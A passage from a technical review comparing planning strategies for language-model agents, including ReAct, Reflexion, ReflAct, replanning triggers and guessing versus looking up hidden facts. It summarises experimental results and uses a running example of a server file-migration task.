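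The second row supports fixed plans less than it appears to, because agents with all their thoughts at the start still chose actions one at a time and saw each result. The improvement in the three GPT models is therefore evidence against spreading thoughts between actions, but not against seeing each result before choosing the next action. These agents also depended on matching examples. When both examples came from a different chore, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate fell from 46.6% to 10.4%. The filler result is also mixed, since the success rate of Claude Opus, the strongest of the four models, fell by almost half when the thoughts had no content.

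Later experiments support the criticism about when to think, but not about whether thinking helps. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) compared ReAct on ALFWorld with an agent that planned once, at the first step, and then acted on each observation without writing further thoughts. With GPT-4o, ReAct succeeded 85.1% of the time and planning once 85.8%, while an agent that never wrote thoughts succeeded 76.1% of the time. Planning once worked less well for a weak model on a harder test, ScienceWorld, which is a text game of school science experiments. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded there 27.5% of the time with ReAct and 14.7% when it planned once. Kim, Rhee and colleagues attribute this to weaker models losing track of their initial plan.

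### Household robots with unreliable memories

Newer models can run ReAct without worked examples, so copying examples can't explain how they do it. Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, ran ReAct this way with GPT-5.6 Luna in October 2026. Their simulated robot had seven household jobs. One was to heat some bread, take it to a bedroom desk, put a water bottle and a clean towel next to it, and turn off the living-room lights.

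The robot began each run with a memory of the house that was accurate, incomplete or out of date. The objects it needed were in plain view, shut inside a cupboard or fridge, surrounded by distracting items, missing but with an acceptable substitute available, or missing with no substitute. Each planner attempted each of the 90 combinations five times, for a total of 450 episodes.

All three planners used the same model and the same twelve robot skills:

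- **ReAct** chose one skill at a time from camera images, its record of the house and its past actions.
- **VLM-TAMP**, a hierarchical planner, had the model write subgoals, and a conventional planning program turned them into sequences of skills. It could replan when the robot ran into difficulty.
- **Tru-POMDP**, a belief-based planner, had the model guess what the user wanted and where unseen objects might be. It gave each guess a weight, updated the weights after every action and searched ahead for the best next step.

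An episode counted as a success only if the robot met every criterion for the job. If an object was missing and had no substitute, the experimenters dropped the criteria that required it.

| | ReAct | VLM-TAMP | Tru-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes, out of 450 | 246 | 306 | 303 |
| Success rate | 45.3% | 32.0% | 32.7% |
| Average share of criteria met | 72% | 51% | 56% |
| Episodes with a precondition error | 46.0% | 13.8% | 23.1% |
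| Episodes with repeated actions | 2.4% | 30.2% | 41.1% |
| Failed with an object in the wrong place | 29.3% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Failed with an object not placed at all | 12.9% | 34.9% | 30.4% |

ReAct did best even though it made a precondition error in almost half its episodes, typically by trying to handle an object before going to it. After the failed attempt, the robot could walk over and try again, but the same error would have ended the episode in the October test against formal semantics.

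VLM-TAMP made the fewest precondition errors, probably because its planning program checks preconditions before the robot moves. It typically failed by stopping at the end of a planned sequence with part of the job undone. Every action had succeeded, so nothing prompted it to replan.

Tru-POMDP's score is a poor measure of the value of keeping explicit beliefs, because in 17.8% of its episodes the model returned no usable guesses and the planner stopped before taking any action. Excluding those roughly 80 episodes would raise its success rate to about 40%, much closer to ReAct's.

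Muriki and colleagues also scored efficiency. For each episode they calculated

$$C \times \frac{A^{\text{ref}}}{\max(A, A^{\text{ref}})}$$

where C is the share of criteria met, A is the number of skills the robot attempted, and A^ref is the number a person used for the same job. ReAct averaged 0.71 with an accurate memory, 0.55 with an incomplete one and 0.52 with an outdated one. Even the last figure is higher than the best average of either rival (0.47). But if observations simply replaced the robot's guesses with facts, a bad memory should have cost ReAct less than this.

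ReAct's score also fell more than the other planners' scores when the experimenters hid objects (18.8 points) or removed them (14.0 points). In some runs with a missing object, it kept returning to places it had already searched. An empty shelf is evidence that the object is somewhere else or not in the house, but the agent has to remember that the shelf was empty and draw that conclusion. The other two planners scored higher with an outdated memory than with an accurate one. Muriki and colleagues suggest that mismatches between memory and observation may have prompted useful exploration, but their data cannot confirm this.

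The study shows that choosing one action at a time can beat two more elaborate ways of using feedback, at least in a simulated house where the robot can usually pick up a misplaced object again. It does not compare ReAct with a fixed plan, because all three planners could change course during a run.

### Learning from a failed attempt

A ReAct agent can keep making the same mistake even when all the evidence is in its transcript. Reflexion makes the agent stop and write down what went wrong. In Shinn and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, the program ended an attempt if the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times or took more than 30 actions. It then prompted the model for a lesson, reset the room and started again.

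In one of their examples, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It searches six drawers, finds the mug on desk 1 and takes it. The lamp is also on desk 1, but the agent goes to desk 2, tries to use a lamp that isn't there, and fails. In its lesson, it notes that the lamp is on desk 1 and that it should go there first. On the second attempt it does so and finishes in three actions.

Resets alone explain some of the improvement over repeated attempts, because any agent may succeed on a second try. Shinn and colleagues therefore gave plain ReAct the same resets without the lessons. It stopped improving after six or seven attempts, while the agent with lessons kept solving new tasks through the twelfth. The lessons did not help on WebShop, where the experimenters stopped after four attempts because they saw no improvement.

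The agent also needs a reliable sign that it has failed. Shinn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 difficult programming problems in Rust. It solved 60% unaided and 68% when it wrote tests, ran them and reflected on the failures. When it reflected without running tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell when a program was already correct, and so it damaged working code. The agent that deletes exports gets no sign of failure until the next morning.

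A reset lets the agent try again in a world whose hidden facts it has partly learned. "The lamp is on desk 1" is useful only because the lamp will be on desk 1 again. In the file task, the agent learned too late that this billing program uses this folder, and that fact may never matter again.

*ReflexGrad* (2025) raises the related objection that a lesson saved for the next attempt cannot help an agent that runs out of steps on the current one.

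*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) proposes a smaller reset than restarting the whole task. The program saves checkpoints during the task, and when an attempt goes wrong, it restores an earlier one but keeps a separate memory of what the agent has learned. The agent has to treat some of this memory with caution, because observations that depended on undone actions may no longer be true. For example, after a rollback the agent could remember that the new server has room for photos, but it should not assume that photos is still there. The method works only where the program can restore the environment, which rules out the old server in the file task.

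### Reflection within one attempt

ReflAct moves reflection to before each action. Kim, Rhee and colleagues first studied how a thought affects a model's next action. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ALFWorld and measured the entropy of its choice of action, which is high when the model spreads probability over many actions and low when it strongly favours one. Writing a thought first cut the average entropy from 1.23 to 0.30. The model followed its thought closely, whether or not the thought was true, and ReAct failed some tasks that the same model completed without thinking. A thought is therefore a small commitment, and a false one can mislead the agent just as a false assumption in a plan can.

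In one failed run, an agent looking for a bar of soap took a soap bottle from a cabinet, put it back, and decided to search the same cabinet again. ReflAct replaces ReAct's instruction to think about the next action with an instruction to reflect on the agent's state in relation to the goal. When the agent was given such a reflection at the same point in the run, it looked elsewhere and found the soap.

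GPT-4o's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 85.1% with ReAct to 93.3% with ReflAct, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 29.1% to 60.5%. Reflecting before acting also helped more than reflecting after a failure. Kim, Rhee and colleagues gave the ReAct agents Reflexion's lessons over three trials, but the agents still scored below ReflAct's first attempt. Adding the same lessons to ReflAct with GPT-4o raised the success rate only from 93.3% to 94.8%, or two more tasks out of 134.

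The instruction may not account for all of the improvement, because the experimenters also rewrote the worked example in the prompt to include reflections, which is a significant change given Verma and colleagues' results. A separate comparison using Llama 3.1 8B does suggest that the content of the reflection matters, because agents that merely stated their situation, their goal or both did worse than ReAct. All four models in the study are now old, and a current model trained for long reasoning may review its situation without being told to.

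ReflAct can help an agent recover from a mistake that leaves the world unchanged. One agent tried to cool a lettuce while standing at the countertop, and nothing happened. It reflected that it had to be at the fridge, went there and succeeded. In the file task, an agent that compares its situation with the goal before the deletion might notice that it requires every record to survive, and that the agent has not yet checked whether anything is still writing to exports.

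## The case for replanning only at chosen moments

An agent with a fixed plan never reconsiders it, and a step-by-step agent reconsiders after every action, so in both cases the designer sets the timing before the task begins. Other researchers want the agent to decide during the task when to reconsider. One reason, given by Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), is that deliberation takes time, and the world may change so much in the meantime that the agent's reasoning no longer applies.

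### Bold and cautious agents

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. It used Tileworld, a grid on which holes appear and an agent scores by dealing with them before they disappear.

*Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) compared two kinds of agent at many rates of change in their world. A bold agent kept walking towards the hole it had chosen whatever happened, while a cautious agent chose again before every step. When planning took no time, the bold agent scored higher if the world changed slowly, but the cautious agent overtook it once the rate of change reached about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80.

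The cautious agent sometimes lost even when planning took no time, although it could always have kept its old plan. Both agents headed for the nearest hole, so the cautious one probably wasted steps turning aside whenever a nearer hole appeared. When each plan took four time steps to make, the cautious agent's performance fell the most because it stopped to plan after every move.

Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, found that commitment helped over a wider range of rates of change. Her version of Tileworld had several kinds of goal, and thinking used up time. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change. The most committed agent never did worse than the least committed one, and its advantage grew as the world sped up, peaked, and then shrank. The advantage was smaller in a slow world because agents had time to think anyway, and it shrank in a very fast one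 because agents that stuck to their plans missed too many opportunities. Pollack's committed agents could also interrupt a plan for something that looked important enough, so they were less rigid than Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent.

Schut and Wooldridge then built an agent that decided when to reconsider. It divided the average distance to a square on the grid by its estimate of how many holes had appeared since it last deliberated, and reconsidered if its target was farther away than the result. If the average distance is 10 and four new holes have probably appeared, the threshold is 2.5, so an agent six steps from its target reconsiders and an agent two steps away carries on. When planning took no time, it beat the other two agents at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent with far fewer moves. But Schut and Wooldridge had told it how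 often holes appear, which an agent on an unfamiliar server would not know.

### Planning advantage and planning cost

Schut and Wooldridge took their general rule from earlier work by Russell and Wefald: deliberation is worth the expected improvement in the agent's next action, minus the cost of the time it takes. Paglieri and colleagues apply the same idea to language-model agents. They define the planning advantage as

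$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\big]$$

Here c_t is everything in the agent's prompt at step t, p_{t−1} is its current plan, and p_t is a new plan that the model might write. V is the agent's expected reward if it follows a given plan from step t onward. The formula averages over possible new plans because the model may write a good one or a bad one.

Against this advantage they set three costs:

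$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

The token penalty is proportional to the length of the plan, and the latency penalty reflects the time the agent spends writing it. The last penalty, for instability, is modeled as k · f · (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans, and k is a constant. Frequent planning does little harm if the plans are good, but an agent that often writes poor plans keeps changing direction. The agent should replan when the advantage exceeds the total penalty.

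Suppose the agent in the file task is about to delete the exports folder, and there is a 20% chance that the folder is in use. With the same values as before (1 for deleting an idle folder, −5 for deleting one in use), the current plan is worth −0.20. A plan that redirects the address first is safe either way and worth 0.90, slightly less than 1 because of the extra work. If the model produces this plan 70% of the time and repeats the old one otherwise, a new plan is worth 0.70 × 0.90 − 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.57 on average. The planning advantage is 0.57 − (−0.20) = 0.77.

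Suppose the penalty is 0.02 for using 200 tokens and 0.03 for the delay. If k is 0.2, the agent plans every fourth step, and its plans have an average quality of 0.6, then the penalty for instability is 0.2 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.02. The total penalty is 0.07, so the agent should replan.

An agent that believes the folder is idle gets a different answer from the same formula. It values the current plan at 1 and a new plan at 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.93. The advantage of replanning is −0.07, so the agent deletes the folder. The rule gives good timing only if the agent already suspects something may be wrong.

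### How often to write a plan

Paglieri and colleagues first tested fixed planning schedules. They prompted Llama-3.3-70B to write a plan at every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on, or never. They ran each schedule with 100 random seeds. One environment was a graph in which the agent sees only the connections near its current node and must reach a target. The other was Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights off creatures.

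Paglieri and colleagues found that agents that planned at intermediate frequencies did best in both environments. In the graph, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most, and the agent that never planned also backtracked a lot. They measured backtracking by counting how often an agent returned to the node it had occupied two steps earlier. In Crafter, the agent that planned at every step scored barely higher than the one that never planned and used 69 times as many tokens.

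These schedules varied how often the agent wrote a plan, but the agent always received a new observation before each action, even when it never planned, so none of them tested a fixed plan. The results support keeping a plan in the prompt for a few steps as a guide, but they do not show that an agent can safely act without new observations between plans.

The best frequency also depended on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the graph when it planned once at the start or not at all, possibly because the task was easy for it. Llama 3.1 8B did much worse in Crafter the more it planned. In a set of text games called TextWorld, planning helped only moderately, and the results were noisy. These models are all old now, and a model that reasons before each action may need written plans less often.

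### Training an agent to choose

When Paglieri and colleagues simply told models to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either at every step or never.

They therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. First, the 70B model played 1,024 games of Crafter, planning every 2 to 12 steps, and the smaller model learned to imitate those games, including whether to write a plan at each step. They then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for doing well in the game. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same actions with the plans removed. The table shows the average Crafter scores.

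| Agent | When it plans | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no training on the game | never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no training on the game | every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no training on the game | every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | when it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, imitation and reinforcement learning | never | 0.298 | 878 |
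| 8B, imitation and reinforcement learning | when it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The trained 8B agent slightly outscored the best 70B agent with 85% fewer tokens, but this is little evidence about timing because only the smaller model had trained on the game. It is fairer to compare the two 8B agents with the same training. The one with plans scored 0.387, and the one without scored 0.298. However, Paglieri and colleagues did not train an 8B agent to plan at a fixed interval, so the gain could come from having plans at all rather than from writing them at well-chosen moments.

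According to a language model used as a judge, the trained agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 16% and 35%. The timing improved, but about two in five plans still fell into neither group.

When the researchers penalized the agent for the tokens in its plans, it planned less often and wrote shorter plans, and its score hardly changed. They suggest that a well-trained agent does much of its planning implicitly as it chooses actions. If so, explicit replanning may matter most in situations the agent has not trained for.

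### Triggers

Most designers set the timing of replanning by writing a rule, or trigger, that calls the planner when some condition holds, rather than by training. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, still lists when to replan as an open question and describes a single interval as unlikely to suit every situation.

The simplest trigger is **a fixed interval**, which prompts replanning whether or not anything has changed and can interrupt a plan that is going well. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players prepare soup together. A language model wrote action sequences for both players, and the experimenters sometimes made a player drop an item or scattered the contents of a pot. A small neural network compared the remaining plan with changes in the kitchen and triggered replanning when the plan seemed out of date.

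With this detector, the trained system completed 94.1% of the disturbed games, compared with 82.3% without it and 23.5% when it replanned at fixed intervals. Each version appears to have played only about 17 games, judging from the error ranges, so the detector's lead may amount to two games. A version without reinforcement learning, which had narrower error ranges, completed 88.7% with the detector and 81.4% without it. The detector made no difference when nothing disturbed the kitchen.

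The collapse under periodic replanning probably happened partly because the model had been trained to write one long plan. A model without that training still completed 64.7% to 76.5% of the disturbed games when it replanned periodically. In Honor of Kings, a battle game where opponents keep moving, the trained system did slightly better with periodic replanning (73.0% to 77.1%) than without the detector (71.4%), and best with the detector (86.3%).

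**A rejected action** is a more selective trigger for replanning. After a failure, Huang and colleagues prompt the model to plan from the failed step. They also instruct it to choose a smaller goal or infer what is missing if the problem looks unsolvable with the available information. Some hybrid designs also become more cautious after a failure.

In classical planning, an agent replans when it observes a different state from the one it expected, even if nothing has failed. This works badly when perception is unreliable, according to *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026). A vision-language model may describe the same scene differently each time it looks, so the agent replans constantly. The proposed system instead replans when the plan has become too unlikely to succeed, an action appears unsafe, or the plan has run out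 without reaching the goal.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) tests surprise as a trigger for replanning in a version of Overcooked with unfamiliar partners. The agent keeps a probability for each job the partner might be doing, such as washing plates. If the partner's actions become very unlikely under the agent's best guess, the agent drops its own job and replans. To avoid reacting to a stray movement, it does this only if the guess had been stable, the agent had been confident in it, and the agent has not just replanned.

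They compared this trigger with three others. The table gives the average reward in three of their nine settings, with the number of replans per game in brackets.

| Kitchen and partners' preferred work | Surprise | Every 10 steps | Partner finishes a job or holds a relevant item | A language model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 (2) | 1,490 (43) | 1,510 (169) | 1,480 (119) |
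| Open, chopping and cooking | 337 (2) | 515 (15) | 304 (50) | 403 (34) |
| Ring-shaped, fetching ingredients | 506 (9) | 416 (53) | 455 (111) | 558 (103) |

The rewards varied so much between games that most of these differences mean little. In the first setting, for example, the standard deviation for replanning on surprise was 410. Replanning on surprise earned similar rewards in most settings with a small fraction of the replans, but replanning every ten steps did clearly better on average with partners who preferred chopping and cooking.

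Goel and colleagues also tested the replanning trigger separately from the information behind it. In the first setting, an agent that only read the probabilities in its prompt earned 1,190, while one that used them only to decide when to replan earned 1,405. Knowing that the partner had changed jobs was less useful when nothing made the agent reconsider its plan.

**A staleness score** measures how far the world has moved since the agent made its plan. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, save a snapshot of the scene at that moment and later calculate

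$$\text{staleness} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,c_i$$

Each c_i measures one kind of change since the snapshot: elapsed time, the agent's own movement, changes in objects, and changes in a hazard such as fire. Each w_i sets how much that kind of change counts, and the agent discards the plan when the weighted total reaches a threshold.

Changes to valuable objects count for more. An object of value v has weight 1 + βv, and the measure of object changes is the weighted share of objects that have moved, become visible or hidden, or been rescued. Suppose β is 1 and the room contains a handbag worth 5 and three hairbrushes worth 1 each. The handbag has weight 6 and each hairbrush has weight 2. If only the handbag moves, the measure is 6/12 = 0.50. If only one hairbrush moves, it is 2/12 = 0.17. With a threshold between these two values, the agent would replan in the first case but not the second.

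Designers still have to choose such weights and thresholds. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), a robot that switched plans when its uncertainty rose packed a drawer successfully 74.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% without switching. However, its designers had to calibrate the trigger by hand for the task.

### When the world does not wait

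Crafter pauses during each model call, so latency had effectively no effect on the agents in Paglieri and colleagues' experiments. Zheng and colleagues had agents rescue objects from simulated fires, floods and storms in a simulator that kept running during each call. Without the pause, the share of value that GPT-5 rescued from fires fell from 0.73 to 0.35, no better than a simple rule-based agent that decided instantly.

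Planning several rescues in one call recovered much of the loss. Across the three hazards, an agent that did this and kept the plan until it became stale averaged 0.40, while the best ordinary language-model agent averaged 0.25. Adding a second model that checked the current action in the background raised the average to 0.44. The comparison does not separate the effect of the staleness score from the effect of making fewer calls.

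Liu, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* that slow replanning can also trigger more replanning, because a late plan delays the agent's actions. In their home-navigation test, the agent reached its goal every time, but 85.5% of its replanning calls missed a 2.5-second deadline. Their controller imposes a minimum wait between calls and makes the agent follow a new plan for a minimum number of steps, unless failures persist. Shortening the prompt for each call cut the missed deadlines to 4.7%.

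*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) notes that a new plan can be out of date before the model finishes writing it. When this happens, replanning once is not enough, and the agent has to check again just before it acts.

### When no evidence arrives

The strongest evidence for choosing carefully when to replan comes from a study of robot routing that did not use language models. *Should I Replan?* (2026) reports 12,000 simulated runs in which a moving obstacle, invisible to the planner, delayed some of the robots. Replanning at a random moment saved little on average. A trained predictor with one chance to replan recovered 94.6% of the available savings. It relied mainly on observed delays and how they spread to other robots, which were visible effects of the hidden obstacle.

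The file task gives the agent much less evidence for deciding when to replan. No action fails before the agent deletes exports, so a rejected action cannot trigger a new plan before then. Surprise can trigger one only if the agent sees something unexpected, such as a new file in the folder, and it will not see a new file unless it lists the folder again. The part of a staleness score that tracks changes in objects also depends on listing the folder again. Elapsed time still raises the score, but a score that rises only with time works much like replanning at fixed intervals.

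An agent that replans every four steps would happen to do so just before the deletion, after it has made the four copies. But a new plan based on the same information may still include "delete exports", so the agent needs to gather new information as well as replan. It may also miss or misread signs that are already in its transcript.

The simulated household agent in *Ego2World* (2026) replans after a failed action, and also when it has not seen an object it needs for a set number of steps. In the second case, it first goes back to observe the object. An agent using this rule on the server would list exports again before deleting it, if enough steps had passed since it last looked.

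An agent can also run the check whenever it adopts a new goal, without waiting for a set time to pass or a visible change. The agent in *Verify--Backtrack Loop* (2026) checks whether it is ready to pursue a goal when it adopts that goal, as well as after a failure or a significant change. In the file task, the agent would check when it took up the goal of deleting exports, while the records still existed. The check would protect the records only if the agent thought to ask whether any program was still using the folder.

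## What a wrong guess about hidden facts costs

A plan that relies on guesses about several hidden facts fails if any guess is wrong. If the plan needs k guesses, and each is correct with probability p independently of the others, they are all correct with probability pᵏ. Even if each guess is correct 83% of the time, three guesses are all correct only 57% of the time (0.83³), and ten are all correct only 16% of the time. These percentages are higher if the guesses tend to be right or wrong together.

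A wrong guess doesn't always ruin the task. In the file task, the agent can recover if it is wrong about the space on the new server, but not if it is wrong about exports.

When the environment only refuses the action, and the refusal reveals the true fact, an agent with k guesses can expect k(1 − p) rejected actions, or about 0.5 for three guesses at 83%. A more careful agent looks up each fact first. Suppose that each lookup takes one model call, and so does each new plan after a rejection. The guessing agent then saves kp calls overall, and guessing pays if each rejected action does less damage, measured in model calls, than

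$$\frac{kp}{k(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At 83% the limit is 4.9 calls, and at 50% it is one call. Under these assumptions the limit is the same for long and short plans, because the number of guesses cancels out. The pᵏ formula matters when a single wrong guess cannot be undone.

### Guessing and looking on the same problems

In October 2026 Huang and colleagues compared conservative agents, which relied only on known facts, with aggressive agents, which guessed the missing ones. The conservative agents planned only as far as a nearby subgoal, such as entering an unexplored room, and then planned again from what they found there. The aggressive agents planned all the way to the goal and replanned only after a rejected action.

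Each kind of agent came in two versions. In the direct version, the model wrote the actions itself. In the formal version, it described the world in PDDL, and a conventional planning program worked out the actions.

The first test had 100 navigation problems, each with nine rooms. The agent knew which room it was in and which room held a coin, but not how the rooms were connected. In some runs the aggressive agents also received ten statistics about the layouts, for example that room 3 lies directly west of room 8 in 83% of them. The second test had 100 household problems adapted from ALFWorld, in which the agent had to find an object in one of five rooms and put it in a particular place in another. This test came with no statistics, but the objects were in realistic places, so a model could use common sense to guess where to look.

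The table shows results for the direct version. Navigation results are averaged over Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and household results over only the last two. A failed attempt is a round of planning that ends in a rejected action.

| Test and agent | Solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.37 |
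| Navigation, aggressive | 99% | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Navigation, aggressive with statistics | 100% | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Household, conservative | 100% | 0.74 | 5.79 |
| Household, aggressive | 99% | 2.75 | 3.74 |

Nearly every agent solved nearly every problem, partly because the limit on attempts was generous. In the navigation test, guessing without statistics reduced calls by 13% and caused almost three failures per problem. Guessing with statistics reduced calls by 42%. In the household test, guessing from common sense reduced them by 35%.

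The formal version was less reliable. Qwen solved only about three quarters of the navigation problems with either strategy, mostly because it wrote faulty PDDL. DeepSeek's conservative agent failed 1.59 times per problem, nearly always because it forgot to update its own location in the file. Relying on observed facts alone is therefore safer only if the agent records them accurately. In the household test, DeepSeek solved 75% of the problems when it guessed and 63% when it didn't, while Qwen solved 26% and 30%, respectively. The conservative agents also had more failed attempts in this test than the aggressive ones.

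A wrong guess did not always produce an immediate error. The simulator carried out moves by direction, so an agent that planned to go west into room 3 could end up in room 5 without getting an error. This happened in 20% of the aggressive agents' planning rounds. In almost all of those rounds, the environment rejected a later move in the same plan, so the agent still discovered the mistake. In the file task, however, the server would not reject any step after the agent deleted exports.

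### The break-even price of a rejected action

These results make it possible to calculate how expensive a failure can be before guessing stops paying. Let C be the number of model calls per problem and F the number of failed attempts, with subscripts for the conservative (c) and aggressive (a) agents. If a failure costs as much as x model calls, guessing is cheaper when

$$x < \frac{C_c - C_a}{F_a - F_c}$$

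C already includes the call that writes the new plan, so x covers only other damage, such as lost time or a broken object. Huang and colleagues give the averages by the length of the shortest route to the coin. Each cell in the middle three columns of the table shows calls, then failures, and the formula gives the last two columns.

| Shortest route | Conservative | Aggressive | Aggressive with statistics | Break-even price | Break-even price with statistics |
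|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 3.14, 0.02 | 2.93, 1.93 | 1.83, 0.83 | 0.11 | 1.6 |
| 3 moves | 4.33, 0.06 | 3.76, 2.78 | 2.20, 1.20 | 0.21 | 1.9 |
| 4 moves | 5.82, 0.03 | 5.00, 4.00 | 4.05, 3.05 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| 5 or 6 moves | 6.62, 0.07 | 5.24, 4.24 | 3.87, 2.87 | 0.33 | 1.0 |

On the shortest routes, guessing without statistics saves 0.21 calls but adds 1.91 failures, so it is worthwhile only if a failure is less harmful than about 0.11 extra calls, or about one second of delay if a call takes ten seconds. With statistics, this limit rises to 1.6 calls, or 16 seconds. The drop at four moves may be chance, since only 13 problems had routes of that length. For the household problems, the averages in the earlier table give a limit of about one call.

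Under the simple formula p/(1 − p), a limit of 0.11 corresponds to guesses that are right about 10% of the time, and a limit of 1.6 to guesses that are right about 62% of the time. The 62% is well below 83% because the ten statistics covered only some pairs of rooms, and the agents had to guess the rest.

If a copy fails for lack of space, the agent loses a second or two and has to make a new plan, which is within most of the limits for which there are statistics. Losing a day of payment records is far worse than making two model calls.

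### When a probability becomes a fact

Huang and colleagues also found that the models treated the statistics nearly as facts. The researchers counted the unseen room connections that the aggressive formal agents wrote into their PDDL files. When the agents had the statistics, they drew more of these connections from the statistics, and they used the high percentages much more than the low ones.

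This is partly because the PDDL files could not express that a door exists 83% of the time, so the model had to either include the door or leave it out. The prompt also included an instruction for aggressive agents to infer whatever was missing, and it listed the statistics under the heading "Common Sense Knowledge". Even a model that weighed the odds perfectly would have written down the most likely connections.

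Mistakes made when the models already had the correct information are better evidence. In a control test, the description listed every connection, so the statistics were useless. Adding them still lowered the share of problems that the aggressive formal agent solved from 100% to 94% with DeepSeek and from 98% to 91% with Gemini. In most of the new failures, the agent tried a move that contradicted the description. When the map was hidden, Gemini sometimes wrote a likely connection back into its file after an observation had shown that it did not exist, and its moves that contradicted known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem. The other two models showed no such rise. When the models wrote their plans directly, adding statistics to a full map reduced the number of problems they solved by at most two in 100.

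A similar loss of uncertainty can happen in an agent's memory. *Belief Memory* (2026) argues that existing memory systems store noisy observations as definite conclusions. In the file task, "one folder in five is in use during such moves" could become "exports is idle".

### Switching between the two

Huang and colleagues tried two ways of combining guessing and looking. The "fixed" hybrid guesses until it has failed a set number of times, then becomes conservative. The "free" hybrid lets the model choose in each round whether to guess or look.

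With statistics, the fixed hybrid averaged 1.05 failures and 2.87 calls in the direct version, between the two pure strategies. By the break-even calculation, it has the lowest combined total of the four designs only when each failure counts as about 1.1 to 1.5 calls. It also becomes careful only after a failure, which doesn't help if the first failure loses the records.

The free hybrid had 1.39 failures with statistics and 1.47 without them, compared with 1.53 and 2.80 for the purely aggressive agent. Its number of calls stayed within 0.1 of the aggressive agent's in both cases. DeepSeek and Qwen evidently guessed less when they had less information, while Gemini kept guessing. The models can therefore judge to some extent when a guess is reasonable, at least when the gap in information is as obvious as an unlabelled map.

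### What the comparison leaves open

Huang and colleagues recommend guessing when the statistics are reliable and failures are easy to recover from, and looking first when failures are serious or irreversible. Their experiments support the advice about guessing better than the advice about looking, because every rejected move left the world unchanged and no failure was serious.

The statistics were also exactly right, because Huang and colleagues calculated them from the test problems. An agent on a real server would have statistics from other customers' servers, or none. If the models trust such statistics too much, wrong ones could do more harm than none, but nobody tested this.

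The conservative agents never received the statistics, because choosing a door based on a probability counts as commitment under the study's definition. The 42% saving therefore combines the benefit of having the statistics with the benefit of basing a plan on them. An agent that used the statistics only to decide where to look first might keep much of the saving and avoid most of the failures.

Counting calls may also make the aggressive agents look more efficient than they are. They wrote more text per call in the navigation test, and the token counts leave out the models' hidden reasoning.

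### Planning to look

Researchers in classical planning had already built agents that use guesses to decide where to look. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2012) describes a planner called SDR, which starts with the set of all states the world might be in, without assigning them probabilities. It picks one state and plans as if future observations will match it. However, it may include an action only if the agent will know, before taking it, that the action's preconditions hold.

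In one example, a patient has one of n diseases, each with its own test and treatment, and the wrong treatment does harm. If the planner assumes disease 4, it plans to run test 4, read the result and give treatment 4. If the test is negative, it rules out disease 4 and makes a new plan for another disease. A wrong guess means an extra test for the patient but never leads to the wrong treatment.

Every failed plan rules out at least one possible starting state. Brafman and Shani used this to prove that an idealised SDR, which tracks every possible state, always reaches the goal after a limited number of plans. The proof requires that the agent can always still reach the goal and confirm that it has done so, whatever it has already done. It also assumes that observations are always accurate, so it doesn't cover a check that catches the billing program only 60% of the time.

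SDR checks for danger only when an action's preconditions require it. One of its test problems is a grid with hidden monsters, which the agent can smell from neighbouring squares. In the usual version, the agent may enter a square only if it knows the square is safe, and SDR crossed grids of up to 20 by 20. Brafman and Shani then removed this precondition and let the monsters kill the agent. SDR failed on every grid, because it planned for one arrangement of monsters, in which its route was safe, and never used smell to check. CLG, an earlier planner that considers every possible arrangement, solved all of these problems.

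Deleting exports is like walking into an unchecked square in the second version, because the server allows the deletion even if the folder is in use. A designer could make "nothing is writing to this folder" a precondition of deletion, but would first have to realise that this matters.

In another version, a monster sends the agent back to the start. The agent then saves steps by entering unchecked squares near the start and checking squares farther away, where a mistake wastes more steps. SDR did not take this difference into account and always entered without checking. On an 8-by-8 grid it needed 35 actions on average, while a variant that favoured sensing needed 69. Too much checking can therefore also waste actions when a mistake loses only a few steps.

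### Giving the model a belief

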